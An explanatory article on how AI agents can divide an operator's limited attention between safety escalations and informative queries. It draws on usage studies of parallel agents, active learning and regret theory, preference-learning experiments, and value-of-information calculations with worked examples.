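# How an AI agent should divide limited human attention between safety escalations and informative queries

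## Two reasons to interrupt a person

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal through steps it chooses as it goes, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Agents usually work under some supervision from an operator, the person who sets the task and whom the agent can stop to ask something before it continues. Research papers also call the operator a supervisor, mentor, reviewer or expert. An operator can probably answer everything one agent asks, but often cannot keep up with six. Someone then has to decide which requests deserve an answer and which the agents should never have sent.

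Suppose an operator at an online shop has several agents running at once. One agent has found a folder of what look like old log files and asks for permission to delete them. Another is writing a daily sales report and asks which time zone it should use to separate one day's sales from the next, a question that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses to illustrate agents competing for one person's attention. A wrong guess about the time zone would do little damage today, but the same question will come up in every later report, and one answer settles it for all of them. The operator's answer about the folder may be useless once the folder is gone, but if it holds the only copy of something, nobody can undo the deletion.

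The request to delete the folder is a *safety escalation*, a request that a person check or take over a decision now because the agent might cause harm by acting alone. The question about the time zone is an *informative query*, a request chosen for how much the answer will improve the agent's later decisions. An escalation is worth more when the harm is more likely or larger, and when the operator has a better chance of spotting it. A query is worth more when its answer will change more later decisions. Both draw on the same *attention budget*, the limit on operator effort over a period, counted in requests, minutes or interruptions.

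### How many agents one person now supervises

The largest body of usage data comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted how many agents each user ran at once, ignoring overlaps of less than 30 seconds. More than 10% of users ran three or more at some point each week. In the week before June 11, 2026, 67.4% of users outside OpenAI on organisational accounts and 63.9% of those on personal accounts never ran two at once. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% reached five or more. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, since its staff know the tools well and face no limits on use. Its figures are better read as a guide to what people do once agents are cheap and familiar.

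Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers who regularly run coding agents in parallel, most commonly in three sessions at once. All 14 described coordinating and monitoring the agents as a burden. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but these were also the signals they missed most consistently. Some returned to a window to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question.

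Better displays help with part of this. When 16 developers used a dashboard and planning tool built by Long and colleagues, they finished short coding tickets at a 63% higher rate and supervised, on average, one more agent at peak. They did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. The tool made it easier to see that an agent needed something, but no easier to work out what to tell it.

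Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The study identifies human attention as the bottleneck on what the agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), waiting for human input accounts for 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model.

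*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. This seems a fair objection, since an idle agent does little harm in itself and a delay is only a loss if somebody needed the work sooner. But the figure for reading time still matters, because reading time limits how much agent work a person can check, however patient everyone is. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a shift from commands to "attention allocation" as the central matter in overseeing software.

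### What the budget counts

The three units for an attention budget are not interchangeable, and Wang and colleagues separate them in their model of several agents with one human. Each question adds one penalty for the interruption, when the notification arrives, and another for the person's time, when the answer is sent. A task also adds a penalty for every period in which it stays unfinished. An agent can keep searching old records after it asks a question, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. In that case, the operator has been interrupted but has spent no time answering.

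An invented example shows how the ranking of questions depends on the unit used to measure attention. Suppose the log folder has a 2% chance of containing data that would cost $3,000 to rebuild, and the operator would certainly notice that data. Checking the deletion is then worth $60 and takes one minute. The answer about the time zone would save $2 of corrections on each of 50 later reports, so it is worth $100, but the operator needs ten minutes to find out how the finance department closes its books. A third agent has five questions about the layout of product pages. Each is worth $30 and takes two minutes, and all five arrive in one message.

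| Request | Value per request | Value per minute | Value per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to delete the folder | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Time-zone question | $100 | $10 | $100 |
| Five layout questions in one message | $30 | $15 | $150 |

An operator who can take only one request should take the time-zone question. An operator with ten minutes should approve or refuse the deletion and then answer four of the layout questions, for a total of $180 in nine minutes. If the operator will tolerate only one interruption, and each message counts as an interruption, the layout questions rank first and the deletion ranks last.

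Counting interruptions also favours batching, because a second question in the same message doesn't interrupt the operator again. Batching works well for informative queries, many of which can wait a few hours, but badly for safety escalations, because the agent must pause until somebody looks or the chance to prevent the harm passes.

The right unit of attention depends on what runs out. It is probably interruptions for someone who has their own work to concentrate on, and it is minutes for a full-time reviewer, though a tired reviewer's last minutes may be worth less than the first. Counting requests makes the mathematics easier but treats a one-minute approval and a ten-minute investigation as equal. Whatever the unit, when the budget is binding, spending one more unit means the operator gives up value elsewhere.

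The charge for interrupting can by itself change when an agent should ask. Wang and colleagues consider an agent whose only remaining task is to find one missing fact. There is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The charges are 0.1 for each search, 1 for an answer, and 1 for each period of delay, and the human is available half the time. With the same initial uncertainty in every case, the agent should ask at once if the interruption charge is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

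### Learning from someone who answers only some of the time

Several branches of machine learning study settings where a person gives only a few answers. In these fields, a *label* is the person's answer about a particular case, whether it is a category, a correction or a verdict of safe or unsafe.

In *active learning*, the algorithm chooses which cases a person labels. Suppose an agent has to sort 1,000 supplier invoices into expense categories and may ask a person about 20. It does better to ask about an invoice that could plausibly go under either travel or training, particularly if 80 others look much like it, than to pick invoices at random, since most of those would be obvious.

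*Selective sampling* means that labels exist only for the cases the system chose to send to a person. For example, an agent might draft outgoing emails and refer only those that mention money to its operator. After a month it has a good record of its mistakes about money, but no record of the emails that disclosed a customer's address, because nobody looked at them. If it learned from this record alone, it would conclude that its privacy judgements were fine. Safety escalations tend to create this gap because they collect labels where the agent already suspects danger.

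In *learning to defer*, the system learns which decisions to make itself and which to hand to a person. Suppose a customer-service agent gets 99% of password resets right, the same as a human colleague, but 80% of refund disputes, where the colleague gets 95%. It should keep the resets and hand over the disputes. This comparison matters more to the decision than the agent's confidence. If some disputes depended on facts that neither could discover, and both were right 60% of the time, handing them over would gain nothing, even though the agent would be very unsure. An active learner asks now so that it can ask less later, whereas a system that defers well may keep sending the same kind of dispute to the same person indefinitely.

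Theorists measure an algorithm's performance by its *regret*, the total shortfall of its results against a stated benchmark, such as the mentor's own policy. If the mentor would have completed 95 of 100 tasks correctly and the agent completed 88, the agent's regret is 7 tasks. Against a flawless benchmark it would be 12, so a regret figure means little without its benchmark. Theorists mostly care about how the total grows. Suppose regret against the mentor is 10 after 100 tasks and 100 after 10,000. The total has grown tenfold, but the average shortfall per task has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01, so the agent's average performance is approaching the mentor's.

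### Uncertainty that an answer removes, and uncertainty that stays

An agent can be unsure for two reasons, and which one applies determines whether it learns anything from an answer. More labels would remove *reducible* (epistemic) uncertainty, but *irreducible* (aleatoric) uncertainty remains however many labels the agent collects.

Suppose an agent finds an undocumented in-house command called "tidy". The command either clears only temporary copies or clears the originals as well, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. Because the command does the same thing every time, one sentence from the operator would permanently resolve the uncertainty.

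Now suppose the agent moves files to a backup disk with a command it has used 10,000 times. The copy was corrupted in 200 of those transfers (2%), with no pattern that anyone can find. Unlike a label on the unfamiliar command, an operator's inspection of one more copy would teach the agent almost nothing, because its estimate of the failure rate would rise to 2.01% at most. The inspection is still useful if it happens before the agent erases the original, because it saves a file one time in fifty. But the next transfer will need inspection just as much, and so will every one after that.

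Some standard probability makes the split exact. Let the outcome be 1 if the action goes wrong and 0 if it does not, and let θ be the true rate at which it goes wrong, which the agent may not know. Then

Var(outcome) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)].

Var(θ) is the agent's uncertainty about the rate, which labels reduce. The other term is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the rate exactly. For "tidy", θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so Var(θ) is 0.25, the other term is zero, and all of the uncertainty is reducible. For the backup, Var(θ) is about 0.000002 and the other term is about 0.0196, so almost none of the uncertainty is reducible.

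So the chance of trouble alone is a poor guide to which questions are informative. A remote service that fails at random half the time has the same 50% chance of trouble as the undocumented command, but after a few hundred calls the agent no longer needs to ask about the service's failure rate. The chance of trouble alone is also a poor guide to danger, because it leaves out how bad the trouble would be.

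The line between the two kinds can also move, because whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the agent observes. If someone noticed that the corrupted backups were all files above a certain size, what had looked like chance would turn out to be a rule the agent could learn.

### One answer can do both jobs

"Safety escalation" and "informative query" describe purposes, and a single message can serve both. If the agent asks what "tidy" does just before running it, the reply may prevent a loss within the next minute and will inform every later use of the command. Another example Wang and colleagues use is an agent that is building a checkout and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The reply can stop the shop from charging its next customer the wrong amount, and it also sets the rule for every customer after that.

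How much an agent learns from an escalation depends a good deal on the operator's reply. A plain "No" keeps the log folder safe today. If the operator adds that the auditors need everything in that folder for seven years, the reply takes a few seconds longer, but the agent also learns what to do with next month's logs. The agent has to remember the reply after the session ends, or the operator will have to give it again. An accounting system that classifies each request as either safety or learning will undervalue the fuller reply, because it counts only one of the two benefits.

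## What a limited number of labels can teach

An informative query is worth the operator's time only if the answer improves enough later decisions, and how much an answer helps varies widely. In the best cases theorists have found, seven well-chosen labels can replace about a hundred random ones, but in other cases choosing labels carefully doesn't reduce the number needed.

### Finding a threshold in seven questions

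Suppose an agent prepares photographs for the online shop and can compress them by any amount from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as far as possible). The operator is happy with the pictures up to some level of compression and unhappy beyond it, but cannot say where that level is. The agent can only show the operator a picture and ask whether it is good enough.

The agent can find the threshold efficiently by binary search. It starts with a picture at 0.5. If the operator accepts it, the threshold must be higher, so the agent tries 0.75 next. If the operator rejects it, the agent tries 0.25. Each answer halves the possible range. After seven answers the range is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008, so the agent knows the threshold to within 0.01.

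If the agent showed pictures at random levels instead, it would waste most of the answers. Once the operator has accepted 0.4, the agent learns nothing by asking about 0.2. Only the highest accepted level and the lowest rejected level matter, and with n random labels each of these is about 1/n away from the threshold on average. The agent therefore needs on the order of 100 labels to get within 0.01 of the threshold.

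In general, reaching an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) labels if the learner chooses the cases, or on the order of 1/ε if they are picked at random. An error of one in a million takes about 20 chosen labels or roughly a million random ones. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) describes this as an exponential improvement over *passive learning*, in which the learner doesn't choose which cases get labeled.

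An agent at work usually has to take cases as they come rather than invent its own. It can still save labels by asking only when a new case falls between the highest level it knows to be acceptable and the lowest it knows to be unacceptable. After t cases that gap is about 2/t wide, so the agent asks less and less often. If the threshold is in the middle and all levels are equally common, it asks about 18 questions in its first 10,000 cases, half of them in the first 100.

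### Asking where the answer is in doubt

*Uncertainty sampling* extends the idea behind binary search to problems with more than one parameter to learn, which most problems have. The learner requests a label for the case on which its current model is least confident. Usually, a person first labels a few cases and the model trains on them. The model then makes a prediction for every unlabelled case, the person labels those with the least certain predictions, and the model trains again. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit when the model gives two answers equal probability, 0.47 bits when it gives one of them 90%, and 0 when it gives one of them 100%. With the photographs, the least certain case is the one in the middle of the gap, so uncertainty sampling and binary search choose the same photographs to label.

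The method relies on the model's confidence, so if the model is confidently wrong about a group of cases, the agent may never ask about any of them. Entropy also combines uncertainty that more labels can reduce with uncertainty that they can't, so an agent that followed it alone would never stop asking about the remote service that fails at random half the time.

*Disagreement-based selection* uses a list of possible rules instead of one model's confidence. The learner keeps every rule that fits all the labels so far. If all the remaining rules give the same answer on a new case, the learner accepts that answer. If any two disagree, it requests a label and discards the rules that the label contradicts. As long as the true rule was on the original list and every label is correct, the learner never makes a mistake on a case it decides without a label.

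According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), this method needs roughly C · v · log(1/ε) labels to reach an error of ε. Here v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the rules are by the size of the largest set of cases they can label in every possible way. For thresholds, v is 1. C is the *disagreement coefficient*, which depends on the rules that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of cases. It is the share of cases on which at least one of these rules differs from the true one, divided by r, for whichever r makes this ratio largest. Thresholds that are wrong on at most a fraction r of cases can lie on either side of the true one, so together they differ from it on up to 2r of cases, and C is 2.

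The formula holds because roughly C · v labels from the region where the rules disagree are enough to halve that region, and log₂(1/ε) halvings bring the error down to ε. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) states that active learning works well when the rules that perform well give the same answer on nearly every case. Its algorithm saves further labels by skipping many questions inside the region of disagreement when their answers would do little to identify the best rule.

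### When choosing saves nothing

Suppose the operator accepts every level of compression except a narrow band, say from 0.62 to 0.63, where a software fault leaves stripes across the picture. Until the agent tries a level in that band, every answer is an acceptance, which rules out only the bands that contain the level just tried. Finding the first striped picture therefore takes on the order of 100 questions, however well the agent chooses them. Binary search can locate the band's edges only after that. The formula leads to the same conclusion. If the true rule is that no level causes stripes, a rule with one band of width r is wrong on only a fraction r of cases, but bands of that width could be anywhere. The ratio is therefore 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks.

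Rare harms often pose the same problem, since an agent learns little from a long run of harmless commands about which unusual command would do damage. One remedy is to let the operator volunteer an example. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* studies a request in which the person supplies a case that every rule under consideration gets wrong, or reports that there is none. For narrow bands, this kind of request can be exponentially more powerful than asking for labels. An operator who remembers the striped pictures could save the agent 100 questions by mentioning them.

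*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives a general test for when choosing which cases to label helps. It uses the *star number*, the size of the largest set of cases in which switching to another rule can change the answer on any one case without changing the others. For thresholds the star number is 2, because only the nearest case on each side of the threshold can change alone. For bands it is infinite, because a narrow enough band can pick out any single case. Active learning clearly beats passive learning when the star number is much smaller than v/ε. If the labels can be wrong with probability up to β, this limit shrinks to (1 − 2β)v/ε, so a labeller who is wrong a quarter of the time halves the limit.

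Binary search is especially vulnerable to wrong answers because it never rechecks them. If the operator answers each question wrongly 5% of the time, there is a 30% chance that at least one of seven answers is wrong. A mistake at the first step leaves the agent searching the wrong half. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the risk to about 5% but requires 21 labels. This reduction depends on the operator's errors being independent, since someone who has misunderstood a question will give the same wrong answer three times.

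*Activized Learning* (2011) proves that for any active learner, there is a noisy problem on which a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels and the active learner's rate is no better. But *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that can find good questions where they exist. The number of labels it needs exceeds that of the best possible algorithm by at most a factor logarithmic in the number of candidate rules.

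### Ten thousand decisions and a few hundred labels

The results so far cover how many labels an agent needs to learn a good rule, but not the mistakes it makes while learning. Those mistakes can do harm when the agent is already at work, so its regret matters too. In *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) studied a learner that has to guess on every case and sees the right answer only if it asks, which it can do only a limited number of times. They found matching upper and lower limits on how well such a learner can do.

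The simplest strategy is to ask at random. Suppose there are T cases and enough budget for about k labels, so the agent asks about each case with probability k/T. Suppose also that some learning algorithm has regret of at most R(T) when it sees the answer to every case. The agent runs this algorithm but updates it only on the cases it asked about. Its regret over all T cases is then at most

(T/k) · R(k).

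Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for one algorithm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any full-feedback algorithm whose bound R is concave, meaning that its growth never speeds up.

In the proof, about k cases reach the algorithm, so its expected regret on them is at most R(k). Because R is concave, this bound holds even though the exact number of cases varies. A coin flip picks these cases regardless of difficulty, so the agent does no worse on average on the cases it didn't ask about. Its expected regret over all T cases is therefore at most (T/k)R(k).

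The value of extra labels depends on how R grows. For many problems, R is proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so the bound is proportional to T/√k, and quadrupling the labels halves the regret. R is constant when one of the candidate rules always agrees with the operator and the algorithm can make only a limited number of mistakes before it settles on a rule that fits. The bound is then proportional to T/k, and doubling the labels halves the regret. With 10,000 cases, and regret counted in mistakes, the two bounds compare as follows.

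| Labels (k) | Bound if R(k) = √k | Bound if R(k) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 400 | 500 | 125 |
| 1,600 | 250 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 |

The value of a label also falls as labels accumulate. In the square-root column, the 101st label lowers the bound by about five mistakes, but the 401st lowers it by only about 0.6. An agent that already has many labels should therefore need a stronger reason to make another informative query.

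Asking questions at random also lets people estimate how often the agent is wrong overall, which they can't do from a record of suspicious cases alone. But an agent can often manage with fewer labels by adjusting the probability of asking as it learns. In simulations of 50,000 rounds, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that such a learner had only slightly more regret than one that saw every answer, while collecting far fewer labels.

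In the basic setup, the answer arrives after the agent has acted, so it helps only with later cases. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) studies questions that also settle the current case. One example is a platform that can send a limited number of posts to human reviewers and must moderate the rest automatically. The paper measures regret against the best single action in hindsight. With k questions over T cases, regret is proportional to T/√k when k is small, as in the basic setup, but to T²/k² once k passes about T^(2/3). For 10,000 posts, the change comes at about 460 reviews. Leaving out constants, 1,000 reviews would give a regret of 100, compared with 316 if the answers came too late to decide the posts themselves. A question that settles the current case and informs later ones can therefore reduce regret by far more than the mistakes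 it prevents directly.

### Asking about cases outside familiar territory

Disagreement-based selection is hard to run in practice because the list of possible rules can be endless. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut for systems that answer customers' questions. A language model turns each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that acts as a position on a map, with similar questions close together. Each possible reply is a label, and an expert can say which reply is right.

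For each label, the system stores the questions to which the expert gave that label. Their *convex hull* is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. If a new question falls inside a hull, the system gives that hull's label. Otherwise, it calls the expert and adds the question to the hull for the label the expert gives. When the true region for each label is also convex, every hull lies inside its true region, so the system never gives a wrong answer and all of its regret comes from calls to the expert.

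When the embedding has d dimensions, regret after T questions grows no faster than (log T)^d. In one dimension, with N labels, the expected number of expert calls is at most 2N · log(T + 1), and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. With two labels and 10,000 questions, the expected number is at most about 37.

These results assume that the questions are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, that the true regions are convex, and that the expert is always right. The distribution must leave no part of the map empty and crowd no part too heavily, although in one dimension it only needs to give each exact question zero probability. If an opponent chooses the questions, regret grows in proportion to T whatever the system does, because the opponent can also use binary search to place each new question near the boundary, where the system is still unsure.

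The guarantee is also weak until T is at least exponential in d. With 20 dimensions, e^d is already about 485 million questions, and the embeddings in the experiments had between 784 and 4,096 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the hulls cover almost nothing at first, so the system would call the expert about nearly every question.

Réveillard and colleagues therefore added a tolerance, τ. The system guesses a label if the question is at most τ times as far from that label's hull as from any other. With τ = 0 this is the original rule, and with τ = 1 the system practically never calls the expert once every label has an example. They tested it on questions from Quora that fell into 1,103 groups, scoring a correct guess as +1, a call to the expert as −1 and a wrong guess as −10. It had less regret than the three alternatives they tested, and fairly high tolerances worked best. But with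 a tolerance above 0 the system makes mistakes, and nobody has yet proved a limit on its regret.

### Choosing which feedback to collect for a language model

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and the developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the choices directly. In both methods, each label is one choice between two responses, so the active learner decides which pairs people should compare.

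*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) has the largest reported saving in labels. It describes training a model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair a person would choose. The algorithm then asked about the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. This variance estimates the part of the uncertainty that more labels could reduce, so it is zero when every network gives both responses a 50% chance of being chosen. When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

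Asghari and colleagues' method matched standard RLHF with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000. Only part of that reduction came from choosing which pairs to compare. Updating the language model as choices arrived helped a great deal even with random pairs, whereas the standard method collected all its choices before training. The "human" was a simulator, a reward model trained on real human feedback, and its choices followed the same mathematical form that the learner assumed. The researchers also project a thousandfold reduction at one million choices, but that figure extrapolates far beyond their data.

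Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or outperformed existing methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. They collected responses from 30 language models and selected pairs in which one response was probably much better than the other. Another language model provided all the labels. After DPO on these pairs, the average benchmark score rose by 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.016 for pairs chosen purely for uncertainty. For training a reward model, however, choosing pairs by uncertainty worked about as well as choosing them at random.

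*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for nearly the opposite choice, that pairs of almost equal quality are the most informative because they are the most ambiguous. The usual model of preferences supports this. If a person picks the first response with probability p, the information that one choice carries about the difference in quality is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 when p is 90%. But if two responses are equally good, training a language model to prefer one of them may do little for its writing, even though the choice helps measure the difference precisely. What counts as an informative query therefore depends on what the developer will do with the answer.

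Other experiments found little or no saving. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a method that picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, and then the pairs of responses that it scored furthest apart. The active method showed no consistent advantage in how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained to be harmless. With random pairs, some training runs collapsed and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, whereas accuracy barely changed with active selection.

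The different sources of responses may explain part of the gap between these results. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models, some much stronger than others, while Oh and colleagues chose among responses from the model they were training, which were probably more alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also used a single model's responses. But Asghari and colleagues used a much more elaborate estimate of uncertainty, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with at most seven billion parameters.

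None of these preference experiments asked people to make the choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), which reports higher accuracy under tight query budgets, also leaves a full test with human raters to future work. The best evidence on human labels comes from a related task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They began with 30 labels from crowdworkers and added 50 in each of ten rounds. None of the four active methods reliably beat random selection. Entropy came closest, with final scores on human labels 0.002 to 0.026 higher than random selection's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model had already removed the comments that weren't about immigration, which probably left active learning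 with less to gain.

Hakimi and colleagues also tested using a language model's labels instead of people's. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of almost 26,000 comments for $28. For three of the four small models, training on these labels gave better results than training on 3,800 human labels that cost $316. But the models trained this way were more confident when wrong, with the share of errors made at over 90% confidence rising from 2–14% to 11–30%. An agent that escalates only when it is unsure would miss more errors as a result, so saving money on informative queries could make its safety escalations worse.

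Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed researchers and practitioners in language processing and found that respondents expect active learning to stay relevant. That seems reasonable, but given these experiments, an agent's designer has good reason to compare any method of selecting questions with random selection before relying on it.

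### Where safety breaks the assumptions

The regret bounds above assume that no single mistake does much harm. The (T/k)R(k) bound assumes that the loss on each case is between 0 and 1. If the worst mistake is B times as bad, the bound is B times as large. With 10,000 cases, 400 labels and R(k) = √k, the bound is 500 ordinary mistakes. If one wrong deletion can be as bad as 5,000 ordinary mistakes, the bound becomes 2.5 million, which is too large to be useful. Random questions offer little protection, because the agent would ask about any particular deletion only 4% of the time and would get the answer after the files were gone.

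The bounds also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They compare the agent with its benchmark on the same sequence of cases, ignoring any effect a mistake has on later cases. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes any error can be corrected later, and that guarantees for irreversible mistakes need a different approach.

Many of the methods treat the operator's answer as the truth. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, argue that active learning often relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when people reasonably disagree. In the TikTok study, agreement among the crowdworkers was only moderate, at 0.43 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An expert who checked 120 of the comments agreed with the majority on 88% of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*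 (2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, describes methods that choose who should answer as well as what to ask. These methods help a developer with many annotators, but not an agent with only one operator.

A wrong label does the most damage when it also stops the agent from asking later questions. Suppose an agent uses the hull rule to sort commands by a single measure of risk, and commands are safe up to 0.6. If the operator mistakenly approves one at 0.9 before the agent has asked about anything between 0.6 and 0.9, the hull of safe commands stretches to 0.9. The agent will then run the unsafe commands between 0.6 and 0.9 without asking, so no later question will correct the mistake.

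## Putting both requests on one scale

An agent choosing between asking a human to confirm a deletion and asking about a time zone needs to measure both requests in the same unit. Decision theorists use the expected loss that an answer prevents. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gave this calculation its standard form. On this view, an answer has value only if it might change what the decision-maker does, however much uncertainty it removes.

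In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Learning the rival bid would raise the company's expected profit 27 times as much as learning its own costs. If the company knew the rival bid, it could bid just below it, while knowing its own costs would only shift its best bid a little.

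### What each kind of answer is worth

Suppose an agent can either act or block, meaning that it declines to act. Each choice a has a loss L(a), measured against whichever choice would have turned out best. Without help, the agent picks the choice with the lowest expected loss. With help, it receives the operator's answer y before it picks. The value of a safety escalation is the difference between the two expected losses:

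V(escalation) = min_a E[L(a)] − E_y[ min_a E[L(a) | y] ].

An informative query has the same kind of value, but at later decisions. Its formula adds up the difference over every later decision t that the answer might change:

V(query) = Σ_t ( min_a E[L_t(a)] − E_y[ min_a E[L_t(a) | y] ] ).

If the answer also helps with the current decision, the sum includes that decision too.

In the backup disk example, 2% of copies are corrupted with no pattern. Action A is to erase an original file after copying it. If the copy is corrupted, the shop loses $1,000 by erasing the original. If the copy is good, the shop loses $30 worth of free space when the agent blocks the erasure. Acting has an expected loss of 0.02 × $1,000 = $20, and blocking has an expected loss of 0.98 × $30 = $29.40. Acting is therefore the better choice without a check, and a perfect check would save $20. If the operator would spot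 only half of the corrupted copies, the check would save $10. Either way, the check helps only with this file, because the corruption has no pattern.

Action B is to run an unfamiliar script that tidies product pages. There is a 10% chance that the script always damages the page, at a loss of $50. Otherwise it always works, with a benefit of $3. Running it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = $5, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 3 = $2.70, so the agent should block it. One answer from the operator settles the matter for good. If the script would come up N more times, the answer saves $2.70 now and $2.70 on each later occasion, for a total of

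2.7(1 + N).

The question is worth $18.90 with six later occasions, slightly less than checking action A, and $21.60 with seven, slightly more. If the check takes the operator four minutes and the question takes three, the check is worth $5 a minute and the question is worth $0.90 × (1 + N) a minute, where N is the number of later occasions. The question is then worth more per minute from N = 5, when it is worth $5.40 a minute.

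The ranking depends heavily on N, which the agent has to estimate. If there is a 90% chance after each use that the shop will need the script again, N averages 9 and the question is worth $27. If the chance is 80%, N averages 4 and the question is worth $13.50. That 10-point drop in probability is enough to reverse the ranking, whether the agent compares total value or value per minute.

The formula also compares asking now with never asking. If the agent can ask the next time the script comes up, waiting costs only $2.70, even if N is 100. An operator who has four minutes now and three more before the script comes up again should check the file first, because the check is useless once the agent has erased the original.

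### More danger can make a check less valuable

For an action with the same stakes as A but a probability p of harm, a perfect check is worth the smaller of 1,000p and 30(1 − p) dollars. This value rises with p to about $29 at 2.9%, where acting and blocking have the same expected loss, and then falls. At 50% the check is worth only $15, because the agent would block the action without it and the operator can only recover the benefit lost by blocking. An agent that ranked escalations by its uncertainty would put the 50% case first, although the check is worth almost twice as much at 2.9%.

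Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this kind of reasoning to a working assistant. His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar, depending on which had the highest expected utility. Asking is less annoying than opening the calendar when the user doesn't want a meeting, but less helpful when the user does. This produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two and opens the calendar above the higher one. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher then.

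For actions like A, the order is reversed, because p is the probability of harm. The agent acts when p is low, blocks when p is high and asks in between. If a check uses $8 of the operator's time, it is worth making when p is between 0.8% and 73%. The $8 has to reflect what else the operator could have done for the agents in those four minutes, not just the operator's wage.

### A price for the operator's minutes

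Suppose request i has value v_i and takes m_i minutes, and the operator has M minutes. Let x_i be 1 if the agent sends the request and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then to

maximise Σ v_i x_i subject to Σ m_i x_i ≤ M.

The standard way to solve such problems is to replace the limit with a charge of λ for each minute. The agent then maximises

Σ (v_i − λm_i) x_i + λM.

Each request now has its own term, so the agent can decide on each one separately. It should ask whenever v_i / m_i is greater than λ. The multiplier λ is the *marginal value of attention*, the value given up elsewhere by spending one more minute of operator time. The right λ is the one at which the accepted requests just use up the budget, or zero if the operator has time for everything. Since the agent can't send half a request, the rule may leave a few minutes unused, but the loss is less than the value of the first request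 that didn't fit.

The table shows that the price affects escalations about actions with the stakes of A differently from questions like the one about the script.

| Price per minute | Check an action like A if its chance of harm is | Ask about the script if N is at least |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% to 87% | 1 |
| $2 | 0.8% to 73% | 2 |
| $5 | 2% to 33% | 5 |
| $7 | 2.8% to 6.7% | 7 |
| $8 | never | 8 |

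At $8 a minute, a check costs $32, more than it could ever be worth. The agent would then block every such action with a chance of harm above 2.9% and carry out the others without review, including the original action A. It would still ask about the script if it expected to need it eight more times.

If the operator's minutes and interruptions are both limited, the agent needs to assign a separate value to each, and a request has to be worth more than the combined value of the minutes and interruptions it uses. The agent may also have to count the delay that answering one request causes for others that are waiting, which Wang and colleagues estimate for each pair of tasks.

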